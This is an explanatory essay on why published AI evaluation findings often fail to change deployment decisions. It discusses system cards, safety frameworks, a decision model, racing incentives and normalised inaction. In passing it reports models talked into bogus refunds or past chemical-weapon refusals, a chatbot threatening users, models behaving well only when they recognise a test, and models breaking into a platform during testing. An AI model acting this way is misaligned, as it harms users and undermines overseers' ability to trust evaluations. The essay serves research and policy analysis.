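# Why repeated published evaluation findings often fail to change AI deployment decisions

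## How an evaluation finding is meant to affect a deployment

An evaluation finding is a result from testing an AI system that bears on whether, or how, people should use it. Universities, journalists, government institutes and the companies that build the systems all publish such findings. Some lead a company to fix a product, hold it back or take it off the market. Others appear repeatedly while the system stays in use or the next version ships on schedule. Explaining the difference requires knowing who is supposed to act on a finding, what kind of evidence should prompt them to act, and what counts as acting.

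### The findings and the people who can act on them

Red-teaming means testing a system by trying to make it fail or cause harm. If a tester poses as a customer of an online shop and talks its chatbot into refunding an order that never existed, the refund is a red-team finding. A bias finding shows that a system treats people differently by sex, race or another trait that should make no difference. Someone sends a CV-screening program the same CV under two names, for instance, and one name gets the lower score. Bias findings often come from an audit, a structured check of a system or organisation against a stated standard, by insiders or outsiders. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks. A chatbot that spots the error in a virus-growing protocol as reliably as a trained virologist has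 such a capability, whether or not anyone has misused it. (Testers also run propensity evaluations, which measure how often a model behaves badly when it has the chance, as opposed to whether it can.)

A finding's implications for deployment depend on how the tester got it. Red-teamers look for failures, so the bogus refund proves that the failure can happen but doesn't show how often it will. *The Illusion of Evaluation* (2026), by Palia, Gully and Brooks of Microsoft, makes this distinction. If the harm is grave enough, the frequency hardly matters. The paper argues that one verified case of a model giving usable help with a chemical weapon may be enough to restrict access to the model.

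Developers, deployers and governments can each act on an evaluation finding. The developer builds the system and the deployer puts it to use, though one organisation may do both. A developer can retrain a model, add safeguards or decline to release it. A deployer such as a hospital or an employer usually cannot retrain the model, but it can refuse to buy the system, limit what it can access or affect, or switch it off. Governments also buy and run systems, and they can make rules for everyone else. A deployment decision is any choice to release, buy, restrict, delay or withdraw an AI system, or to keep using it, even by default.

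Most published evaluations test a model rather than a deployer's particular use of it. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment Relevant Through Context Specification* (2026) argues that deployers lack evidence about what happens in their own setting. Published findings can therefore overstate a deployer's risk or miss it. A shop whose chatbot cannot issue refunds may rightly set aside a finding that the model promises bogus ones. Another shop that gives the same model access to customers' email has a risk that the model's developer may never have measured.

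### System cards and safety frameworks

When a developer releases a model, it usually reports its tests and safeguards in a document called a system card (some companies write "model card" or "model report"). Because the card comes out with the release, most of any effect a finding has on that release comes before publication. Publishing the finding can still lead to later restrictions or repairs, a customer's decision not to buy the model, or changes to the next version.

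A safety framework is a developer's published policy stating which test results call for which safeguards or limits. It sets thresholds, which are test results or levels of risk, fixed in advance, that should trigger a stated action. Amazon's framework, which *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes at length, is unusually specific about who is told of a result. The testing team reports any model over a critical threshold to the senior vice-president for the model's development team, the chief security officer and legal counsel. Senior leaders then approve the safeguards and review the evidence that they work as part of a "go/no-go decision". Crossing a threshold is therefore expected to lead to safeguards, with cancellation as a fallback. The same review gave Amazon only 10% on whether it has designated people who can advise and challenge management on risk.

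### From publication to action

For a published finding to change a deployment, someone with authority over the deployment has to read the finding, believe it, see it as their responsibility, have an alternative to carrying on as before, and choose that alternative. Each step can fail because of incentives or how the organisation works, as well as because of the evidence.

Inside a company, getting a finding read is the easiest step to arrange, because a framework can name who receives it. An outside researcher's paper has no designated recipient. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) covers reports that members of the public submit about a system already in use. It treats what triggers action, and who is responsible for taking it, as decisions to make when setting up the reporting scheme.

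Whether readers believe a finding depends on details that reports often leave out. Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, found that most evaluation reports omit the auditors' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest and the access they had to the model. Small choices of method can also change the finding itself. OpenAI reported that its o3 model scored 59% on a test of virology troubleshooting, the same as the older o1. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, point out that OpenAI had used an easier version of the test, with one right answer to pick per question. When the test's makers ran the harder version, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%, a difference in capability that the easier version had not shown.

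One remedy is for developers to say beforehand what a score will mean. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, asks them to state which scores would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability. In its hypothetical example, untrained people score 60% on a multiple-choice test that is easier than real laboratory work. A model that scores below 60% almost certainly lacks expert skill, but one that scores above 60% might have it, so the developer needs to test further.

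Responsibility is harder to assign when the developer and deployer are different organisations, because each controls part of what went wrong. Palia and colleagues note that a product can inherit a model's tendency to fail, though its failure rate may differ from the one measured in the laboratory. They want every evaluation record to name the person who accepts the remaining uncertainty and to list the events that would reopen the decision.

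The firm must also be able to act on the finding. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, prove a simple version of this point: if a firm's repairs cannot respond to test results, because it has no capacity or has fixed the schedule in advance, the tests are worth nothing to it, and their net value is minus their cost. In their example, a firm has two faults of unknown size and time to fix one. Without a test, it picks at random and removes the average fault. With a perfect test, it removes the larger, so the value of testing is proportional to E[max(δ₁, δ₂)] − E[δ], where δ₁ and δ₂ are the sizes of the two faults and E[δ] is the expected size of either. If one fault causes a loss of 10 and the other a loss of 2, a random choice saves 6 on average and an informed one saves 10, so the finding is worth 4. If the firm can fix both at no cost, the finding is worth nothing, since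 the firm would fix both anyway. The theorem concerns a firm's own repairs, and a finding the firm cannot use may still be worth a good deal to a customer or a regulator.

*Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) describes the intended sequence as running from risk assessment through test requirements, test runs and results to a final decision: deploy or block the system, raise or lower its autonomy, send cases to a human, or undo a change. Continuing without changes can also be a reasonable choice when a manager has read the finding, believed it, had the means to act and judged the risk tolerable. This differs from never reading the paper, although the product looks the same in both cases.

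### Levels of response

How far a reaction goes is its level of response. The CV-screening program can illustrate each.

| Level | What it could look like |
|---|---|
| None | Seller and employers carry on as before. |
| Statement | The seller disputes the test or promises to look into it. |
| Repair | The seller retrains the program so that the name no longer moves the score. |
| Restriction | An employer lets the program sort applications but not reject them. |
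| Delay | The seller holds back the next version until it passes a re-test. |
| Withdrawal | The seller takes the program off the market, or an employer stops using it. |
| New rule | A government requires a bias audit before any employer may use such a program. |

The order is only rough, because a tight restriction may prevent more harm than a two-week delay, and a new rule applies even to products that nobody tested. Abandonment is an organisation's decision to stop building or using a system because of actual or possible harm. It includes both withdrawing a system and cancelling its release before anyone outside the developer has seen it.

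A repair and a cancelled release are both "action", and it is tempting to count them together. But a repair changes a system to reduce a reported fault while keeping it in use, so people remain exposed to whatever the repair missed. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, show how much can remain. They gave four models a set of chemistry questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge, and OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both got 70–75% right. Then they reworded the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make. GPT-4o complied with half of them, o1 with fewer than 15%. The safeguards on o1 held far better, but the knowledge behind them was about the same, and it would be available to anyone who tricked the model past its refusals, retrained it or stole it. A model that never ships offers outsiders no such way in, short of theft. (The models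 are old now and the test was a demonstration, not a full safety assessment.)

Deciding to repair a system also requires different evidence from deciding to approve it. According to Palia and colleagues, one verified serious failure can justify a repair even when nobody knows how common it is, while approval for a particular group of users may require tests of the finished product, monitoring and a plan for incidents. *From More to Better* (2026) similarly separates results that guide repairs from results that can block a launch. A coding assistant's weakness at one debugging task should guide repairs rather than block a launch, unless users encounter it often or it does serious damage.

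Repair can be as good an outcome as withdrawal. If the retrained CV program really does ignore names, the applicants have what they needed. But counting every change as a success doesn't distinguish repaired models from withdrawn ones, while counting only withdrawals misses every fault that a developer fixed.

### Judging whether a finding had little effect

Saying that a finding changed nothing requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without the finding, which nobody observes. Even a firm with full access to its own records can fail to make this comparison. Zhang and Esposito studied Zara, an AI agent that conducts tens of thousands of live job interviews a week for the recruiting firm micro1. From March to August 2026, the firm's reviewers scored 2,611 recordings in batches about two weeks apart. The rate of critical failures peaked at 6.3% and then fell to 2.5%,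 and support tickets about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to tickets about technical problems.

The evaluation findings may have driven this improvement, but the data don't show that they did. Every part of the service was under evaluation, which left no comparison group, and no entry in the record of code changes cites a finding. The timing of the changes doesn't show a link either. Of 27 groups of code changes, 63% came within a week of a completed set of scores, against 67% expected by chance. However, this test could easily have missed a real link. In the authors' simulations, where every change followed a finding with lags spread over three weeks, it detected the link only 37% of the time.

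In one more suggestive episode, reviewers' average rating of a pre-release version of Zara fell from 8.5 out of 10 to 2.9 in early summer. Engineers undid part of their work in late June, and the decline never reached job candidates. Nobody recorded whether the ratings prompted that reversal. If they did, they had the effect a finding should have, but nobody outside the firm could have known. The paper recommends that the firm record which finding motivated each change at the time, and deliberately vary how often it evaluates.

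Delay makes it harder to judge whether a finding affected the deployment. Findings on Zara arrived every fortnight, but the firm changed the live system only three times in five months, so someone checking a month after a given finding could easily have seen no response. Waiting longer makes it harder to attribute a change to the finding, because the system also changes for other reasons. The paper's estimate is that after about five weeks without a test, the firm could no longer tell whether a change as large as its biggest update had taken place. The range around that figure is wide, from 1 to 21 weeks.

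Some changes also happen without announcement. Zara's largest single improvement came in late May, seven weeks after the last logged update. The firm may have changed a setting outside its code, the supplier may have altered the underlying model without renaming it, or the mix of candidates may have shifted. A developer can also use a published criticism when it trains its next model without saying so, in which case outsiders who re-test the product will see an improvement without knowing what caused it.

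Companies seldom publish the reasons behind a deployment decision. In 2025, OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, which would cross its threshold for high risk. According to *new website analyzing ai companies model evals*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the company reported that o3 did well on four biology tests, matching or beating human experts on three, but did not explain why it still judged the model to be below the threshold. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* makes the same criticism of Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Without the reasoning, a reader cannot tell how close a strong result came to stopping a release.

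*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, June 2026) proposes a reporting checklist that addresses this gap directly, condensed from 730 recommendations in 52 papers on evaluation practice. One item covers which concrete decisions a result informs and which outcomes would lead to shipping, not shipping, mitigation, redesign or closer monitoring. If this were recorded before the test, a reader could later compare the promised action with the actual one.

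It is uncertain how many reports already do this. The platform that Reuel and colleagues built covers 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks (standard tests), but it can't provide a count because it has no field for the link to a decision. Its closest figures are discouraging. The median benchmark had 10.7% of the documentation the platform looks for, and the field for a plan registered before the test was always empty. That may be partly due to limits on what the software can gather automatically.

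Reed and colleagues checked only three reports, those on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro from spring 2025. None stated concretely what evidence would have led the developer to a different conclusion about chemical and biological risk. Anthropic did publish thresholds for individual tests, but not how it would combine the results to reach an overall conclusion. These reports were among the most detailed of their time, so other companies' were probably no better, though practice may have improved since. Reed and colleagues accept that a developer may have good grounds for weighing the evidence as a whole instead of committing to a fixed threshold. They ask only that it publish in advance an indicative set of results that would signal a higher risk than it expects, which it would be free to revise.

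## Theory: why a sound finding may change nothing

Before a developer can say which test results would make it hold a model back, it has to decide how likely serious harm must look to justify doing so. Tests can't supply that threshold, because it depends on how bad the harm would be, who would bear it and what the company would lose by waiting. A simple decision model shows how the threshold depends on these factors, and how a sensible decision-maker can read a correct finding carefully, believe it fully and still do exactly what she had planned.

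### A model of the decision

Suppose she withholds a system only if

p × f × H > B

Here p is her estimate of the chance of serious harm, H is the size of that harm, f is the share of it that falls on her organisation, and B is what the organisation would lose by withholding. She withholds once p exceeds B / (f × H), and this is her threshold whether or not anyone has written it down.

Suppose B is 100, H is 1,000 and f is 1, so that her organisation bears the whole harm. The threshold is then 10%. She initially puts the chance of harm at 2%, or odds of 1 to 49. To take account of a finding, she should multiply those odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the result is if the danger is real than if it isn't. A finding with a ratio of 3 raises the odds to 3 to 49, or about 5.8%. She has updated correctly and her estimate has almost tripled, but she still deploys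 the system because the estimate is below 10%. A second finding of the same strength raises the odds to 9 to 49, or about 15.5%, so she withholds the system.

This works only if the two findings are independent, meaning a flaw that distorted one test would not also distort the other. If another team reruns the original prompts on the same model, the result is likely to be the same whether or not the danger is real, so five publications of a finding can amount to little more evidence than one. The rerun's ratio might be only 1.2, which would raise her estimate from 5.8% to 6.8%. She would need four such reruns after the original to get past 10%, and more in practice, because each adds less evidence than the one before.

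If f falls to 0.3, users or the public bear the other 70% of the harm. The threshold then rises to 33%, and two independent findings are no longer enough.

| What she has read | Her estimate of p | Withholds if f = 1 (threshold 10%)? | Withholds if f = 0.3 (threshold 33%)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2% | No | No |
| One finding | 5.8% | No | No |
| One finding and a near-copy | 6.8% | No | No |
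| Two independent findings | 15.5% | Yes | No |
| Three independent findings | 35.5% | Yes | Yes |

If f drops below 0.1, the threshold exceeds 100%. She would then ship even if she were certain of the harm, so no evaluation, however good, could change her decision.

Repairs also have thresholds, but lower ones than withholding does. Say a repair costs 20 and removes half the harm. With f at 1, the repair is worth making once p passes 4%, so a single finding is enough. But because the repair halves the remaining harm, it raises the threshold for withholding the repaired system to 20%, which two independent findings are not enough to reach. So repairs should be common and withdrawals rare, even among people who take every finding seriously.

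All these numbers are invented, and few organisations calculate anything like them, but the model is useful for sorting explanations. If people in the organisation have too little attention to spare, they never use the finding to update p. If the finding is ambiguous, its likelihood ratio is close to 1. If the incentives are wrong, f is small, or a rival would ship the same thing anyway. If acting is burdensome, B is large. The right explanation must also account for the findings that do get a response. Birhane, Steed and Ojewale (2024), in *AI auditing*, assessed audits by regulators, law firms, journalists, academics and others, and concluded that only a subset led to the accountability they were meant to produce. They connect the difference to an audit's design, method and institutional setting, which is consistent with all four explanations.

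### Attention: findings that nobody takes in

A finding that nobody with authority reads leaves p at 2%, however strong it is. One reason findings go unread is the volume of results. According to *From More to Better*, data scientists who evaluate technology products want to keep adding tests as new uses and failures turn up, but each added test makes the results harder to interpret as a whole. Timing also matters. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023) called for results to reach decision-makers early enough to influence a decision, and for organisations to give named, well-staffed teams the job of producing them. Conditions may have worsened since then. Some testers told Axios, for *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), that they were getting days with a new model where they used to get weeks, often through a single connection, shared with other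 testers, that capped how much they could run. Decision-makers who get a result two days before a launch have to consider it alongside all the other launch work.

Findings from outside the company are at a particular disadvantage because they have no designated recipient. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends identifying the "consumer" of a test before building it, and asking whether the score alone will determine the decision or will go to experts first.

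If lack of attention were the main cause of inaction, delivery would matter more than content. A finding that was ignored in a long appendix would get a response if someone sent it to a named person, earlier or in a shorter form. Repetition would help even without new evidence, because each report would be another chance for someone to notice the finding. And the people responsible would not have known about it. Field experiments can directly test whether delivery matters. But lack of attention seems a weak explanation for the largest developers, because much of what their system cards report comes from their own staff, and the companies choose to publish it.

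### Ambiguity: findings that people read in opposite ways

Anton Leicht calls this the "rabbit-duck problem", after the drawing that looks like either animal. His essay *The AI Eval Political Economy*, written when OpenAI's o1 was new, considers results of the form "a model does x under conditions y". People who already feared x see proof that the model can do it. People who didn't fear x point to y and reply that the model misbehaved because the testers set it up to. Leicht thinks both readings are often too simple. Being able to elicit a dangerous capability may just be a by-product of the model's general improvement. But people in the real world also set models up to misbehave, and nobody should want to deploy a system if one bad prompt could cause a disaster.

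In this model, repeating a finding doesn't settle such a dispute. Suppose two people both start at 2%, and the worried one gives each finding a ratio of 3 while the sceptic gives it 1.1. After two findings, the worried one is at 15.5% and the sceptic is at 2.4%, so they have moved apart despite reading the same reports.

Part of the reason is that a capability is only one of several conditions for harm. Suppose that serious harm requires the model to have a certain skill (50% likely), someone to try to misuse it (20%) and the safeguards to fail (20%). Multiplying these gives the original 2% chance of harm. If a test then proves beyond doubt that the model has the skill, the first probability rises to 100%, but the chance of harm rises only to 4%. Even this conclusive result moves the estimate less than the single finding in the earlier example did. This is why Leicht wants more propensity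 evaluations, and more effort to show how much harm a capability would add. He also thinks that the attention market discourages both. A headline reads almost the same whether a model misbehaved in 1% of runs or in 50%, so testers gain little publicity from measuring the rate properly.

In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), Barnett and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies catastrophic risk from AI, argue that tests can set a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper bound. A model that fails a test might succeed with better prompting, extra tools or further training. Their best example is OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, which exploited only 5% of one class of software flaws (buffer overflows) in a standard test. When other researchers gave the same model better tools, it exploited 71% on the first attempt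 and all of them when allowed several attempts.

They see similar gaps elsewhere. Developers hope to spot "precursor" skills before dangerous ones emerge, but no one has shown that the precursors must come first, or early enough to leave time to act. In tests of a model's propensities, misbehaviour when the model thinks nobody is watching is informative, but good behaviour may only mean that the model recognised the test.

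These arguments explain less about inaction than they seem to. They show that a clean result is weak reassurance, so decision-makers should worry more after a pass than they otherwise would, but this doesn't justify worrying less after a failure. If anything, someone who accepts these arguments should start with a higher p. They do explain a related mistake, in which a developer discounts one alarming result because of a long run of clean tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the same gap between tests and actual use, noting that some models scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable ones but made more errors in use.

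Barnett and Thiergart's earlier paper, *Declare and Justify* (2024), turns this argument into a proposal. It lists what must hold before a clean result counts as evidence of safety: the testers have thought of every route to harm, the test tasks are good stand-ins for the dangerous ones, and the testers have drawn out everything the model can do. (It cites Gabriel Mukobi's *Reasons to Doubt the Impact of AI Risk Evaluations*, also from 2024, among earlier work on the limits of such tests.) Developers would have to publish and defend these assumptions, and halt development if outside experts found the defence inadequate. This would reverse the present default, under which a system goes ahead despite such doubts. But Barnett and Thiergart say that many of the assumptions can't currently be justified, least of all for systems that act on their own, so applying the rule strictly would stop a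 good deal of frontier development. A government might want that, but B would be very large, and the government would need an argument about B as well as one about tests.

A change of staff can also make a finding ambiguous. In their study of the job-interviewing agent Zara, Zhang and Esposito found that two reviewers who scored the same batches differed by 0.79 standard deviations, more than the agent's measured improvement of 0.53 over five months. The raw scores flattened when the stricter reviewer joined, and a manager reading them would have concluded that progress had stalled.

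If findings failed to change deployment decisions mainly because they were ambiguous, better evidence would lead to more action. Findings with control groups, realistic settings and confirmation by a different method would change decisions where vivid demonstrations had not, and people who asked for a further test would act when it came back positive. Experts shown an unlabelled result would also disagree about what it meant. Ambiguity does not explain cases where the record shows that a decision-maker accepted the finding and deployed the system anyway.

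### Incentives: harm that falls on someone else, and rivals who won't wait

With a biased hiring tool, f is clearly small because most of the harm falls on applicants, who are not the vendor's customers. Lawsuits, fines, lost sales and bad press raise f because they hurt the organisation that made the decision.

If a rival would release an equivalent system the next month, withholding one may prevent very little harm, yet the developer gives up just as much. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, discuss this problem between countries racing to build AI that matches the best humans at everything. They begin with the payoffs that supporters of racing assume. Each side gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. A side that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. Racing is then the better move whatever the other side does. They then argue that the dangers are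 far worse than supporters admit, and lower the payoff from 2 to 1 when both sides race.

Racing is still a country's best move after that change. It earns the country 1 rather than 0 if its rival races, and 4 rather than 3 if the rival holds back. The evidence was alarming enough to halve the payoff when both race, but it would have to push that payoff below 0 before holding back became the better response to a rival who races. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that only the ordering of their numbers matters, and they allow in a note that catastrophe could be worse than losing. They propose influencing what the other side does, through cooperation or deterrence. Like Zhang and Esposito, they conclude that a test loses much of its value when nobody can act on the result.

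*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models the problem more formally. Two firms each choose a development speed between 0 (a full pause) and 1 (an all-out race), while safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g between those extremes. Nothing goes wrong as long as the more advanced firm stays at or below the level that safety knowledge can handle. Above that level, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and the risk per year rises or stays the same as the gap widens. Each firm's profit grows with its own capability at rate α and shrinks with its rival's at the smaller rate β.

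Two firms that start level, right at the safety limit, do at least as well by pacing themselves together as by racing together if

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

where λ is the yearly risk of disaster from racing, averaged into a single figure. The right-hand side is the profit growth they give up by slowing down. If racing would make both firms' profits grow by 10% a year, and safety knowledge moves at half of racing speed, then pacing is better for both once the risk reaches 5% a year.

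Two firms may keep racing even when both would be better off pacing. Fudenberg and Koh find that only racing is stable when the risk is low, and only pacing is stable when it is high. In between, either can persist, and each firm does what it expects the other to do. The firms in this model know the risk exactly, so applying it to published findings goes beyond the paper, though the extension is natural. A finding that raises everyone's estimate of the risk may change nothing if the estimate stays within the same range, but a great deal if it crosses into the next. In the middle range, a finding that each firm knows the other has read could matter more than a stronger one that each receives privately.

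In the model, firms count only their own lost profits. Pacing would be easier to sustain if they also counted any of society's losses. It is harder to sustain when a firm can hide its progress until release, because a firm that cheats can build a longer lead before its rival reacts. Published findings about AI models still inside the laboratory could therefore support restraint even if they add nothing new about the danger.

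People in a laboratory version of such a race behave roughly as this reasoning suggests. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development, and their choices varied with their opponent's last move and with who was ahead. Those who had fallen behind chose the unsafe option more often. Attitudes to risk alone did not explain the pattern, which is evidence against the idea that people choose unsafe development only because they underestimate the danger. It is unclear how far these results apply to a company with a board, a legal department and billions of dollars at stake.

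Companies' records on their own promises offer weaker evidence. *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, 2026) reports that reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, said Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause at specified danger thresholds. Competitive pressure would lead companies to do this, but so would discovering that the original thresholds were badly drawn.

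If incentives were the main cause, companies would act when there was a change in who bears the losses, even without new evidence. A company that had known about a problem for two years would fix it the week it was sued. Two firms with the same finding would respond differently if one had more to lose from it, and the firm that was behind its competitor would be less willing to stop deployment.

### Cost of action: findings that wait for a cheaper option

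B can be large for reasons other than greed. A hospital that has built its scheduling around one system can't switch it off at short notice, and people who benefit from a product lose something when it is withdrawn. Zhang and Esposito propose using the backlog of findings to identify what a firm lacks. A firm that lets findings pile up is short of repair capacity, while one that acts on each finding as it arrives is short of information. At the firm that runs Zara, critical failures rose for six weeks after an April update before they fell. To Zhang and Esposito, this looks like a finding waiting for a repair, but they add that a policy of bundling changes into a few large updates would have produced the same pattern.

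One way to lower B is to find an option between shipping and not shipping. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) studies this for models that are good at hacking. An attacker needs only to find a flaw and build a way to exploit it. A defender has to find the flaw, write, test and ship a patch, and then wait for users to install it, and once the patch is out the attacker can study it to work out what the flaw was. The attacker keeps this advantage if both sides get a new model at the same moment or if neither gets it. The developer can help defenders by letting them use the model first, which gives them a lead in capability. In the paper's simulations, an early-access period of this kind was best for both the defenders and the developer, even after counting the revenue lost to delay. The figures for what each model can do come from a panel of language models standing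 in for human experts, so the direction of the result deserves more trust than its size. Mozilla used early access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in the Firefox browser before the public could use the model.

For a finding about hacking, the useful question may be how long to delay deployment and for whom. A delay of a few weeks sacrifices far less than cancellation would, so a much weaker finding can justify it.

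If the cost of action were the main cause, organisations would make cheap changes quickly and expensive ones slowly or never. Changes would cluster at times when they are cheap anyway, such as a contract renewal or the next version, and decision-makers would freely admit that the finding was right. This explanation is hard to tell apart from incentives by watching one organisation, because the threshold depends on the ratio of the cost of action (B) to the share of harm the organisation bears (f), so doubling B has the same effect as halving f. Comparing organisations helps, because if a public body that answers for all of the harm also keeps the system running, cost is the likelier reason.

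Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), of the AI Now Institute, point out that societies have not agreed on how much risk from AI is tolerable, whereas nuclear power and other safety-critical technologies work to thresholds agreed during the Cold War. Without such an agreement, they argue, AI companies and some safety organisations have pressed for tolerances skewed by talk of an arms race. In the model's terms, they are claiming that someone has exaggerated B and everyone else has accepted the exaggerated value.

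### Asking for more evidence

A decision-maker who isn't ready to act can always ask for another study. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) treat such requests as a cause of delay in their own right. They write about government, but any company can make the same request. They compare recent statements on AI regulation with a cancer doctor's 1965 testimony to the US Congress on tobacco and a physicist's 1990 case against climate policy, and the wording is uncomfortably similar. In each historical case, industry called for certainty that it had good reason to expect would never come.

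They also argue that the available evidence is biased towards inaction before anyone weighs it. Companies choose what to disclose. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users in February 2023, the company patched it and never published an account of what had gone wrong. Harms that are hard to measure attract less research, and there is no data on harms that have never happened. Lawyers commonly advise engineers not to describe dangers in writing, since a court might later read it.

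Their remedy distinguishes substantive rules, which limit what a developer may do with a system, from process rules, which govern how the developer goes about the work, for example by requiring it to register models, assess risks and report incidents. Thin evidence can be a fair reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they say it is a reason to adopt a process rule sooner.

The decision model supports them, within limits. At the starting belief of 2%, releasing the system carries an expected harm of 20, which is less than the 100 it costs to withhold it. A perfect test would allow society to withhold only in the 2% of cases where the danger is real, at an expected cost of 2. The test is therefore worth up to 18, even while the evidence is far too weak to justify a ban. Developers are best placed to produce this evidence, but left to themselves they have the least reason to, because they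 bear only part of the harm. A developer that bears 30% of it would pay only 4 for the same test, and one that bears less than 10% would pay nothing, since it would release the system whatever the result.

The opposing camp is less opposed than the title suggests. Casper and colleagues quote a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and sixteen others, who held that risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt highly committal policy. That also fits the model, in which costlier actions need a higher p. Casper and colleagues complain that the article's proposed milestones are too vague for anyone to tell when researchers have met them, and that it did not list five authors' industry ties. (It later added a general note that some affiliations were missing.) The ties are worth knowing about, but they don't make the argument wrong. The follow-up in *Science*, *Advancing Science-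 and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2025), by a slightly larger group under Bommasani, accepts that evidence often fails to shape policy.

The historical parallels, tobacco and climate, are both cases in which the alarm turned out to be right. A fair test would also include alarms that turned out to be wrong, where asking for more evidence prevented a mistake. Casper and colleagues also don't measure the burden of the fifteen process requirements they propose. They argue that it would be light, partly because large developers have already promised to do some of the work. A better way to tell honest caution from delay is to ask what evidence would be enough. Someone who wants to know the answer can usually describe a study that would change their mind, and still accepts that standard when the results come in.

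### How inaction becomes normal

The discussion so far has treated each decision separately. Leicht makes the more troubling argument that past decisions affect later ones through normalisation of inaction, in which people see that findings have no consequence and learn to expect none from later findings. When he was writing, no government required a model to pass a particular test before release, and developers' voluntary commitments rarely bound them. Developers released new models despite worrying results published alongside them, and evaluators seldom recommended anything, knowing that they had little say. Leicht argues that each round made the next set of results easier to ignore. He imagines a future debate about whether evaluators should be able to hold up a release, in which sceptics need only point out that evaluators raised concerns about o1, that OpenAI released it, and that nothing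 terrible happened.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the related term "normalization of deviance" for what happens when an organisation relaxes a safety rule, suffers no harm, and comes to treat the relaxed version as the rule. People often apply it to the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) recommends an essay by Johann Rehberger that extends the idea to prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in text that an AI system will read. Willison worries that nobody will care about the weakness until an attack causes serious and visible economic harm.

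A record without visible harm is some evidence that a system is safe. Suppose the decision-maker who reached 15.5% after two independent findings was overruled and the system shipped. If the danger were real, it would have had, say, a one-in-five chance of causing visible harm each year. After three years without any, her estimate falls to 8.6%, which is below the threshold, and she is right to relax about that system.

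People misread a record without incidents in two ways. They apply it to a more capable successor, although three years without incident provide little evidence about that system. They also give short records too much weight. Casper and colleagues note that Challenger had flown nine successful missions before the launch that destroyed it. If a fault causes disaster on one flight in ten, there is still a 39% chance that nine flights will pass without incident.

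The lesson that Leicht fears is worse than either, because readers learn nothing about the system from it. If they see a company ignore a finding and respond by treating later findings as noise, cutting their ratio from 3 to 1.2, they have changed their view of the evidence because of how the company behaved.

Leicht concludes that running more evaluations under present conditions could do harm. He offers an argument but no data. The data would be hard to collect, because a study would have to show that responses to findings of similar quality and severity had declined over the years, and had declined most where earlier findings had gone unanswered. An ignored finding may make the next evaluator less credible, but Barnett and Thiergart value evaluations partly as shared reference points around which people can later organise support for a rule. A finding on the record can also raise f after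 the fact, because it may strengthen a later plaintiff's case. Casper and colleagues cite *Grimshaw v. Ford*, a 1981 US case, as a precedent for companies losing in court when their own documents show that they had discussed a risk.

### When releasing anyway is reasonable

Some findings should not change deployment decisions. *Propensity Inference* (2026), a study of what makes language models take unsanctioned actions, gives an unusually frank account of how one kind of such finding arises. The first tests typically recorded no unsanctioned actions, so the researchers altered the scenarios and reran them repeatedly until the behaviour appeared. As a precaution, they tried each change on a random sample of test conditions rather than on those most likely to produce a failure. Even so, they say it is unclear how well the results carry over to more natural settings.

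Testing until a model misbehaves is a sensible way to compare the factors that make such behaviour more or less common, which was the testers' purpose. But it provides poor evidence that a given model will misbehave in ordinary use. If the testers would have kept going until almost any model failed, a safe model was nearly as likely to fail as a dangerous one, and the likelihood ratio is close to 1. The early tests that found no misbehaviour are also evidence, but they are rarely included in the headline result.

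A long search or a contrived set-up is less reason to discount a finding when the concern is misuse. Someone who wants help with an attack will also keep rewording the request until something works, so a tester's long search resembles a real attack. A contrived set-up weakens a claim about what a model tends to do much more than a claim about what people can get it to do.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, makes a broader complaint about studies of "scheming", in which a model is said to pursue hidden aims. The researchers compare this work to earlier attempts to teach apes language, and ask their colleagues to rely less on anecdotes, include proper control conditions, state their theories clearly and stop describing models as though they had minds. They don't deny that the risk may be real. In the debate that followed, a researcher named Mayne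 told Transformer, for *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, that "scary demos" are a fair way to get policymakers' attention but that people should keep them separate from scientific measurement. That distinction matters for deployment because a manager who saw only the demonstration and shipped the product was not necessarily being reckless.

That defence is weaker now, though. The critique appeared in July 2025. A year later, Axios reported that OpenAI's models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face on their own during safety testing, although nobody had built a scenario in which they were supposed to do so.

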